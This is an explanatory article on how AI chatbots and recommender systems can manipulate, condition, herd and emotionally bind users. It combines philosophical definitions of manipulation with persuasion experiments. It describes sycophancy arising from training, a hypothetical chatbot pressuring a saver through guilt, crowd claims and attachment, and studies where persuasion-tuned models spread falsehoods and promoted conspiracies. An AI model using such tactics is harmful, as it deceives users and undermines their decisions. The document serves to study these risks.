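# Manipulation, conditioning and emotional attachment in AI systems, and how assessors test for them

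## How AI systems come to influence their users

General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, companion apps, and the software that selects videos and posts on social platforms can change what people believe, buy and feel. Much of this influence is welcome, as when someone asks a chatbot to explain compound interest. The concern is influence that people do not notice, or would object to if they did. Regulators, developers and outside researchers now try to describe the forms it takes, measure them in experiments and test for them before a system reaches the public.

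### A savings decision

A woman with £20,000 in a current account might ask a general chatbot, on and off for six weeks, whether to put the money in a savings account at 4 per cent or in a fund that holds shares. This is an ordinary use of a chatbot. OpenAI says people increasingly use ChatGPT for fresh information on subjects including products and finance, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

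The most obvious way the chatbot can shape her choice is through what it tells her. If the fund grows by 7 per cent a year, her £20,000 becomes about £39,300 in ten years, against about £29,600 in the savings account. But if the fund charges 1.5 per cent a year, she ends up with about £34,200. Share prices may also fall by a third just before she needs the money. A reply that leaves out the fee and the risk steers her towards the fund, even if everything in it is true.

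The chatbot also responds to what she does. Suppose it congratulates her warmly each time she reports moving money into the fund, and answers flatly each time she says she is still waiting. An app might add a progress bar or a count of consecutive months. After a few weeks, she may be making transfers partly because she enjoys the response.

An AI system can also influence a user through what it says about other people. If it tells a saver that most people her age have chosen a particular fund, the claim could be true, out of date or invented, and she cannot tell which from the conversation alone.

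Finally, six weeks is long enough for a bond to form. She has mentioned her divorce and her bad sleep, and the chatbot, which stores notes on earlier conversations, asks about both. By the fifth week she opens it at night for company. She would rather not take the question to her sister or an adviser at the bank, and she now gives the chatbot's advice extra weight regardless of its quality.

AI systems can come to influence their users in these ways without anyone at the company planning it. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what these systems are and what their makers adjust them to do.

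### What developers tune the systems on

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. At that stage it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

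A second round of training turns a language model into a chatbot. Human raters read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Developers then use those choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to give any reply a numerical score. In the usual formula, where *r* is a reply's score, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). That chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 73 per cent if A scores one point higher. The developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Once the chatbot is public, users can supply more ratings by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

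A rater gives such a rating within minutes of reading the response and never learns whether the saver ran short of money in the third year. Flattery can earn a high score, just as information can, and this is one way that training can favour manipulation nobody asked for. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

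A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. It usually runs on the same sort of language model, to which the company adds a written personality, a long memory for the user's life and often a name, a face or a voice. Some apps also message the user first. People can also make a companion out of a general chatbot, as the saver has begun to do. A company that sells subscriptions has a commercial reason to tune its companion to make conversations longer and bring more users back the next day. The standard method is to give two versions to two randomly chosen groups of users and keep the version that does better on these measures.

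A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos or posts, each user sees. In its simplest form, it influences users only by selecting and ordering items. A typical system narrows millions of items to a few hundred candidates, predicts how the user would respond to each, and ranks them. Suppose the saver opens a video app, and the candidates include a sober explanation of fund charges and a clip by a man who says he retired at 35. The software estimates a 5 per cent chance that she will click on the explanation and four minutes of viewing if she does. For the clip, it estimates 12 per cent and six minutes. Multiplying the chance of a click by the viewing time gives 0.2 expected minutes for the explanation and 0.72 for the clip, so a system that ranks by expected viewing time puts the clip first. If she watches it, the system uses that viewing in its next prediction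 and is likely to show her more clips of the same kind.

Ratings, clicks and minutes of use are proxies for whether the person was better off, which is harder to measure. They are often tolerably accurate, since people tend to rate useful answers highly and abandon bad products. But when a change would raise these measures without helping the person, tuning still favors it. Companies can add other signals, such as surveys that ask people a week later whether they valued what they saw, but surveys cost money and produce far less data than the billions of clicks companies collect for free.

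### How this differs from advertising and salesmanship

Advertisers and salespeople have always tried to shape choices, and nearly all the features that a chatbot combines in one conversation already exist separately in their work. A good car dealer adapts to each customer, a supermarket loyalty scheme records purchases, television reaches millions, and a casino stays open all night.

If a saver tells a chatbot that she is afraid of losing money, its next reply can address that fear, and it can bring the subject up again three weeks later. A poster can do neither. A human dealer can do both, but only for one customer at a time and only during working hours. The saver is also less on her guard with the chatbot than with an advertisement, because she went to it for help and reads its replies as answers. The company may hold six weeks of her disclosures, while she cannot see how it tuned the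 model.

Scale is the easiest of these features to quantify. At the end of July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, was citing 1.2 billion, and Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes him as saying that the last 200 million had come in two months. A Bloomberg report, relayed in December in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, makes clear that this is a weekly count and puts paying users at over 100 million. OpenAI's weekly figure in February was 900 million.

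Google's AI search features have even more users, though the kind of use is different. Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, recounts that more than a billion people took up AI Mode, a chatbot interface, almost as soon as Google built it into its main search service. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

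These are all the companies' own counts, and they measure different things. Someone who glances at a search summary once a month counts as one user, as does someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night. The totals also don't show how many people ask for advice on an important decision or look for comfort. Even so, if a change in how ChatGPT phrases its advice altered the decision of one weekly user in a thousand, it would affect 1.2 million people.

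The same features are also useful. Adaptation lets a chatbot explain fund charges at a level the saver can follow, memory spares her from starting again each time, and she can ask it questions at two in the morning, when there may be nobody else to ask. Scale also helps the people who check these systems. A developer can examine one model before release and correct a fault for every user at once, which no firm can do with its sales force. Adaptation makes checking harder, because a chatbot gives each person different text. A regulator can watch a television advertisement, but anyone studying a chatbot's influence has to sample or stage many conversations.

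### The 2019 warning and its vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary for these concerns comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, produced in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission had set up the 52-member group and asked it for ethical guidance. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, by Pratesi and Straccia, summarises the guidelines, which rest on four principles. Under the first, respect for human autonomy, "AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans."

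The Guidelines later warn, in a passage on human agency, that AI can shape behaviour through mechanisms that are difficult to detect because they may work below conscious awareness. The passage lists unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning as examples, and treats them all as possible threats to individual autonomy. According to the European Commission, the group turned the voluntary Guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for developers in July 2020.

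The qualifiers "unjustifiably" and "unfair" imply that some influence is justified and fair, but the group did not define where the boundary lies.

Attachment does not appear in either list. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had raised it four months earlier, in a passage on covert AI systems, which people may mistake for human beings. The draft warned that confusing the two could lead to attachment and influence, and said developers should therefore make sure that people know, or can find out, whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. The group acknowledged that its members had not agreed on how far the concerns in that chapter were warranted. The remedy would change little for the saver, who has known from the first day that she is talking to a machine and has formed a bond anyway.

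Four terms cover most of what can happen to her. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, such as rushing her with a made-up deadline. Conditioning is changing how often someone does something by controlling the rewards or penalties that follow, such as the congratulations after each transfer. Herding is getting people to follow what others do, or appear to do, instead of their own judgement. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks out a particular system for comfort and is distressed to lose it. Deception, the remaining item in the 2019 warning, means causing false beliefs and can play a part in any of the four.

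A single conversation, or even a single message, can involve several of them. Suppose that in the sixth week the woman writes that she is having second thoughts about the fund. The chatbot replies that it is proud of how far she has come, that most people her age have already moved their savings, and that it would hate to see her left behind. The praise rewards her earlier transfers, the remark about her age group encourages her to follow the crowd, and the last phrase draws on her bond with the chatbot. Together they lead her to set aside her second thoughts, which the reply never discusses. A fact-checker would find only one claim to look up, the one about people her age, and it might be true.

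## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Fact-checking cannot determine whether a chatbot treated someone fairly, so philosophers have proposed several other tests. These give the same results in clear cases but different results in many cases involving chatbots.

### Five kinds of influence on one decision

Suppose the company behind the saver's chatbot earns a commission if she moves her £20,000 into the fund. The chatbot could set out the likely growth, the 1.5 per cent charge and the chance of a bad year, and argue that ten years is long enough to recover from one. This is rational persuasion, because she can check each step and reject the conclusion. The company could instead coerce her by blocking her bank card until she agrees to the transfer. She would know what was happening but have no acceptable alternative. The chatbot could also deceive her by saying that the fund has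 no annual charge.

A nudge is a small change to how a choice is laid out that makes people more likely to choose one option without ruling out the others. For example, an app might pre-tick a box that keeps three months' pay in a user's savings account, and she can untick it in a second.

A chatbot selling an investment fund could manipulate a customer by mentioning her divorce whenever she hesitates, because she agrees to more when she is upset. Everything it tells her may be true, and she remains free to refuse, but her divorce has little to do with whether the fund is a good investment.

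*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. It does not count coercion as persuasion, because people can at least in theory resist persuasion. Real exchanges often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

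Nudging is harder to classify, and two papers with authors at Google DeepMind treat it differently. El-Sayed and colleagues list default options, a type of nudge, among the means of AI persuasion, some of which are manipulative. The later *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it.

### Four definitions

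*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily discover even if she tried to understand what was shaping her decision. By this definition, an attempt that she notices has failed to manipulate her.

Robert Noggle, a philosopher at Central Michigan University, treats mental states as faulty when they violate certain norms. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. In 1996 he defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), groups this definition with other "trickery" accounts and concedes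 that nagging and peer pressure fit them badly, since both can work without a trick. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle therefore widens the definition to influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state or an act against one's own better judgement, such as when a parent buys a child a phone just to stop the nagging.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks at the influencer's attitude instead. In his definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if two conditions hold:

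- M uses some method to get S to do, think or feel a certain thing.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk calls manipulation careless influence. A car salesman manipulates a buyer if he would use the same line whether or not it helped the buyer see the reasons to buy the car, even if those reasons are excellent.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, proposed in 2016 that an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In *Manipulation* (2025), he doubts that a single definition can cover every case, and offers two quite different accounts meant to capture important ones. He also separates the question of whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. A doctor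 might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk, and might be right to do so. Klenk contrasts his own account with Sunstein's 2016 definition, which is precise enough to test on examples.

### Five hard cases

A father tells his grown daughter, who has booked a trip to New York, that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He admits that he is trying to make her feel guilty, and she cancels. A government puts true but frightening photographs of dying smokers on cigarette packets. A city makes clean energy the default, and customers who want a cheaper supply must opt out. A salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues would think of him in that car, and the buyer recognises the trick. Someone having a panic attack writes to a chatbot, which answers in short, slow, warm sentences without giving information or advice, and the panic passes.

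Whether each counts as manipulation depends on the definition:

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Carelessness about reasons | Too little deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced guilt trip | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes, if he chose it only because it works | Probably |
| Frightening, true warning | No | No, if the fear fits the risk | Depends why officials chose the picture | Arguably |
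| Default option | Only if people miss what it does | Usually not | Yes, if officials chose it only because few people opt out | Unclear |
| Flattery seen through | No | Yes, as an attempt | Yes | Yes, as an attempt |
| Calming by tone | Apparently | No, if she is safe | Yes | Apparently |

Most people would call the father manipulative, but he has hidden nothing. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that if his daughter could not resist the guilt, he coerced her, and if she could, the decision was still hers, though she made it for a bad reason. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the victim. On this account, the same words, spoken with the same intention, stop being manipulation if she sees through them, and a victim who could have seen through them seems partly at fault. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds it all the more appalling that people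 can be manipulated without being deceived.

The father is also a problem for Noggle's 1996 definition, because he sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty. Under that definition, the influencer's own view decides what counts as faulty, so a sincere father does not manipulate. Werner (2024) discusses the definition in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Other philosophers with similar views apply an objective standard. The father then counts as manipulative if the guilt really is excessive, but somebody has to decide how much guilt a daughter should feel. Under Noggle's 2025 account, he can count as manipulative because the daughter makes a mistake by her own standards if she still thinks she should go and cancels only to be rid of the guilt. Klenk also counts him as manipulative, assuming he chose the line because it works. But if he mentions his fear because he thinks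 it is a reason for her to stay, he is revealing a reason, however weak.

Few people object to picture warnings on cigarettes, and their purpose is no secret. Defenders of the hidden-influence account say the government need not also explain the psychology that makes the pictures effective, because smokers need only a roughly correct idea of who is addressing them and why. The influence would be hidden if alcohol companies had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

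Sunstein's wording is harder to apply here, because the picture works through fear and disgust, and a smoker who already knows the risks learns nothing from it. Klenk objects that people often have good reasons for unreflective feelings. But on his own account, a ministry is manipulating people if it picks a photograph only because it cut sales most in a trial, and not if it picks the same photograph because it shows what smoking does to people.

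A customer who is on a default energy tariff and never looks at it holds no false belief about it and feels no misplaced emotion. Noggle's account may therefore not count her as manipulated, even though she pays more than she would have chosen to, unless she took the default for a recommendation. Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and he separates manipulation from unobjectionable influences such as nudges. But a default has most effect on people who are not deliberating at all, so the distinction depends on what counts as "sufficiently". Klenk accepts that officials who choose a method because it works, without caring whether it gives people insight, are manipulating them, but adds that this need not be wrong.

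The fact that something has to be the default does not justify every choice of default, though it is a common defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger on a crowded subway car who is on his way to a job interview. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

The salesman is the worst case for the hidden-influence account. He does everything a manipulator does, but on this account he does not manipulate the buyer, because the buyer notices. Defenders of the account can still condemn manipulative practices, meaning tactics that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they do in a particular case. This idea is useful for testing because a tester can see the tactics before anyone knows their effects. However, it does not help the account explain influence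 that works on people who recognise it. Klenk imagines an online marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear, but she still begins to wonder about having children.

With the panicking user, the hidden-influence account makes the opposite error and treats a kind and useful reply as manipulation. She does not notice that the shorter sentences are slowing her breathing, and in her state she could hardly work it out. The reply also reveals no reasons and does not engage her deliberation. Noggle's account handles the case best, because the reply moves her from panic that is out of proportion to her situation to a calm that fits it. The account also gives a sensible result if her chest pain is the start of a heart attack, because the soothing tone then leaves her calmer than she should be.

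The other accounts can be defended. She wrote to the chatbot for help, so she has a fair idea of what it is doing. Calming her restores her capacity to deliberate, which Sunstein's wording could allow for. Klenk can say that careless influence is often permissible, as he suspects it is between parents and young children, so calling it manipulation is not yet a criticism. This is consistent, but if manipulation includes soothing a frightened person, an assessor who finds it can no longer conclude from that alone that anything has gone wrong.

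### Whether helpful manipulation is wrong

Suppose that at two in the morning the saver is about to send her £20,000 to a cryptocurrency scheme. The chatbot has explained the risks and she has ignored them. It then tells her that her sister would be ashamed of her. She closes the app, and the next day she is glad. The argument that the chatbot still did something wrong has four premises:

1. Manipulation sometimes leaves its target better off.
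2. Even then, there is a moral reason against it. If an honest warning would also have stopped her, the chatbot should have used that.
3. Harm cannot be the reason, because she came to none. The reason must lie in how the influence works.
4. Manipulation works by interfering with a person's own decision-making, which wrongs her whatever follows.

If these hold, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action, but a weightier consideration, such as saving her money, may still justify the action.

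The benefit claimed in premise 1 may be smaller than it looks. Sunstein, writing about coercing people for their own good, notes that people can learn from their errors, which they can't do if others steer them away from every one. The saver may also trust the chatbot less once she works out what it did. These drawbacks make helpful manipulation rarer, but £20,000 is a lot to lose in order to learn from an error.

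Some philosophers dispute premise 2, holding that there is only a presumption against manipulation and that it can disappear entirely. A playwright who plays on the audience's emotions, or a footballer who feints, has no reason at all to stop. Cohen (2025) goes further and argues that manipulation is not typically bad, since people constantly use it to ease one another's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. One can reply that audiences and footballers know what they have agreed to, whereas the saver was asking for advice.

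Sophie Gibert objects to premise 3, arguing that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Perhaps the chatbot betrayed a confidence by using what the saver had said about her sister. In that case the process matters, but calling it manipulation doesn't further explain why it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gibert then has to find, in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, a right that people already have grounds to believe in.

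Premise 4 is the most disputed. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation does not take away a person's choice, and usually relies on the person making one. She also argues that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to reach their own goals, which reduces their autonomy in at least one sense. Massimo Renzo replies that the manipulator uses the person's own capacity for choice as a tool. He thinks this is true even if the person shares the manipulator's goal, because the manipulator has decided on the person's behalf that they will reach it.

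The argument is persuasive mainly because of premise 2. Anyone who wishes the chatbot had found an honest way to stop her already accepts a reason against manipulation that still holds even though she is grateful. Gibert disputes only where that reason comes from.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues base a scheme for AI systems on this distinction. Process harm is the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning, and outcome harm is the damage that follows when an attempt to influence someone succeeds.

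In this scheme, rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she might go on to develop an eating disorder. The listener must be able to follow the reasons, so burying her in technical terms is closer to manipulation disguised as argument. Manipulation always involves process harm, whether or not it leads to a bad outcome. That claim is harder to maintain when the attempt fails, because a buyer who sees through a salesman's manipulation may be insulted, but his judgement is hardly impaired.

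One definition of a manipulative output has three conditions. The output must be likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by misrepresenting information or by exploiting heuristics, which are mental shortcuts, or cognitive biases, the predictable errors those shortcuts lead to. It must also be likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making, which excludes a calming reply that helps a user think. The influence need not be hidden, so an announced guilt trip can qualify. Nor does the definition require intent, though many philosophers do.

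Developers had mostly tried to prevent bad outcomes, such as by stopping models from encouraging self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that this works for clear cases but leaves gaps, because the same advice can have opposite results. Counting calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight. People agree more readily that manipulation is a bad process than they do about many outcomes, and a developer can act on the process without working out what else affected the result. Decisions impaired by manipulation also tend to turn out badly, so reducing manipulation should prevent some bad outcomes too.

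The paper then groups 37 features of AI systems under six mechanisms of persuasion and ranks the mechanisms by their risk of process harm:

| Mechanism | Features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable replies regardless of context; unlabelled synthetic content; misrepresented identity; fake expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Social conformity pressure; stirring up negative emotions; gaslighting; setting groups against each other; scapegoating; threats; empty guarantees and promises of reward | Higher |
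| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I"; human names and roles; simulated emotion; tone of voice; for avatars and robots, appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch and gesture | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; apparent shared interests; mirroring; flattery; sycophancy; claims of a relationship with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring on a first figure; defaults; decoy options; framing as gain or loss; cherry-picking | Intermediate |
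| Personalisation | Remembering the user; using identifying details; adapting to preferences, views, personality or mood | Lower |

Gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own sense of reality, ranks high because it directly damages their judgement. Personalisation ranks low because fitting an argument to a person can help them reason. For example, someone in a hurry may want to know that the train is faster, and someone worried about emissions may want to know that it is cleaner. But personalisation can also make other tactics more effective, such as when a system uses frightening messages because the user is anxious.

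Social conformity pressure is a form of herding, and claims of a relationship relate to attachment. Conditioning appears only marginally, in threats and promises of reward. The listed features are mechanisms of persuasion in general, so an assessor who treated each one as a fault would fail any chatbot that was polite or used the word "I". Assessors can therefore use the list to decide where to look, but they need the three-part definition to judge whether a particular reply is manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues present the list as a starting point and the ranking as a way to set priorities, open to challenge.

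### What each account lets an assessor test

Akbulut and colleagues use proxies to measure the two kinds of harm. For process harm, they count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call propensity, though someone still has to decide which tactics to count. For outcome harm, they measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, which they call efficacy. They argue that a definition limited to harmful results would be too narrow, because the model's behaviour is what a developer can reliably observe before release.

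Under the hidden-influence account, an assessor can explain to people after a conversation what the system was doing and why, and ask whether they had realised. The test would miss open pressure, and a company might pass it by describing its tactics in a notice. Klenk adds that the account makes it tempting for governments to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone, because that is often politically easier.

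Noggle's account fits the hard cases best, and it is fairly easy to apply to beliefs, because the assessor checks whether the user ended up believing something false. It is harder to apply to emotions. For example, whether a saver's fear of a crash is excessive depends on her age, debts and other savings, which a transcript may not mention. The 1996 version is even less practical, because the assessor would need to know what a language model regards as an excessive emotion.

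Klenk's account focuses on the developer's reasons. His example is the reminders sent by the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have kept them even if the reminders revealed no reason to meditate, perhaps because they increase use of the app. A company's design documents and trial results may show whether this is so, but an outside assessor needs access to them. Klenk also acknowledges that very many ordinary sales would count as manipulative, so the assessor needs a further standard to decide which findings matter.

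Sunstein's 2016 wording suits a scoring scale because it makes manipulation a matter of degree. But raters must first agree on how much engagement with a person's reasoning is sufficient, which is a value judgement and can become circular. Suppose the police trick a kidnapper into releasing a hostage. Sunstein would call this justified manipulation, but one could argue that if the trick was justified, it engaged the kidnapper's reasoning as much as he was owed, and so was not manipulation.

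Some philosophers do without a strict definition. Cohen judges whether influence is manipulative by how closely it resembles clear examples, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. A list like that of El-Sayed and colleagues lets assessors do this, since two teams can agree that a chatbot invented a deadline without sharing a theory of manipulation. When a model trained to increase engagement develops a tactic that is not on the list, they will need a theory to decide whether to add it.

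## Persuasion by facts and where it turns unfair

A chatbot that gives a user facts seems to be engaging in rational persuasion. Large experiments since 2025 have found that chatbots are most persuasive when they give facts, or statements that look like facts. Many of those statements are wrong, and users rarely notice.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which of 707 stances to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement, in points, between these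 participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Training with ten times more computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, and among commercial models, which companies tune in different ways, the researchers found no reliable link with size. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages did not clearly persuade people in the United States more than a generic one.

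Later training and instructions made more difference. In one method, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". An instruction to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic one.

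The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using a search-enabled model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. On average 81 per cent were accurate, but most of the changes that raised persuasion lowered that share:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
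| Letting a reward model pick the replies of open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

When every setting was chosen for persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation of this kind contained about 22 checkable claims, of which nearly seven (30 per cent) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six, of which about one (16 per cent) was inaccurate.

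The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of pressing a model for more facts, apparently because it runs short of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. The number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

### Elections, quizzes and human rivals

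Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested similar conversations during real campaigns (*Nature*, December 2025). According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Voters whose chatbot supported the candidate they already preferred moved only slightly. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had similar results. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to an online summary of the article, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

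The researchers had instructed these chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, but the ones arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Its questions had correct answers, so it could show whether people ended up closer to the truth, which the experiments on policy opinions could not. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. A persuader, either a person who could earn a bonus or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People working alone got 70 per cent right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82 per cent with Claude and 78 per cent with a human. When the persuader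 argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 55 per cent with Claude and 62 per cent with a human. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than the humans overall, though it was better at misleading people.

Results like DeepSeek's were common in earlier research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing comparisons and found no significant difference between models and people. Newer models have since outperformed people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading commercial models with elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models' effect was 4.6 points larger. In a later experiment, models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

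When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, a model persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did, but that effect had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

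Shifts in opinion are a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 19.7 percentage point increase in the share of participants who signed a real petition, but no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

### More claims than anyone can check

In the contest with the debaters, the models wrote 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Checking every claim at two minutes each would take more than an hour.

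Such persuasion can be called unfair because it bypasses the listener's reasoning, although every sentence looks like an appeal to it. She can weigh a claim only if she can check it or judge how reliable its source is. If claims arrive too fast for either, she has to go by how much evidence there seems to be. The speaker then wins her agreement through the volume of claims, which has little to do with whether the conclusion is true.

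Some of the evidence fits this account well. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models no longer outperformed debaters who had since received extra coaching. Participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

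But the data don't show why volume works. People may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the objection assumes. Or they may be convinced by reasons in the ordinary way, because each claim adds a little weight or because a longer list is more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener.

Defenders of such persuasion can add that advocacy is normally one-sided. A barrister doesn't argue the other side's case, and the debaters in the experiment didn't either. Listeners know this and discount what they hear. The quiz takers followed Claude's advice less often after it had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong, with the rate falling from 73 per cent to 60 per cent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a similar effect in another experiment, where ChatGPT tried to talk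 people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased.

Those quiz takers could discount Claude because they already knew enough of the answers to notice when it was wrong. A general warning seems to help much less. The American voters knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages shifted views by nearly 10 points on average, and that labelling them as AI-generated made no significant difference. Readers can't learn from such a label which facts the writer left out. Unlike a juror, who hears barristers for both sides, a person alone with a chatbot hears nobody else unless she goes looking.

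### Selective truths

Both positions are easier to judge in particular cases, such as the truthful reply that steers the saver towards the fund by leaving out its annual charge.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, even though fact-checking rated 91 per cent of the theories and only 6 per cent of the model's claims as false.

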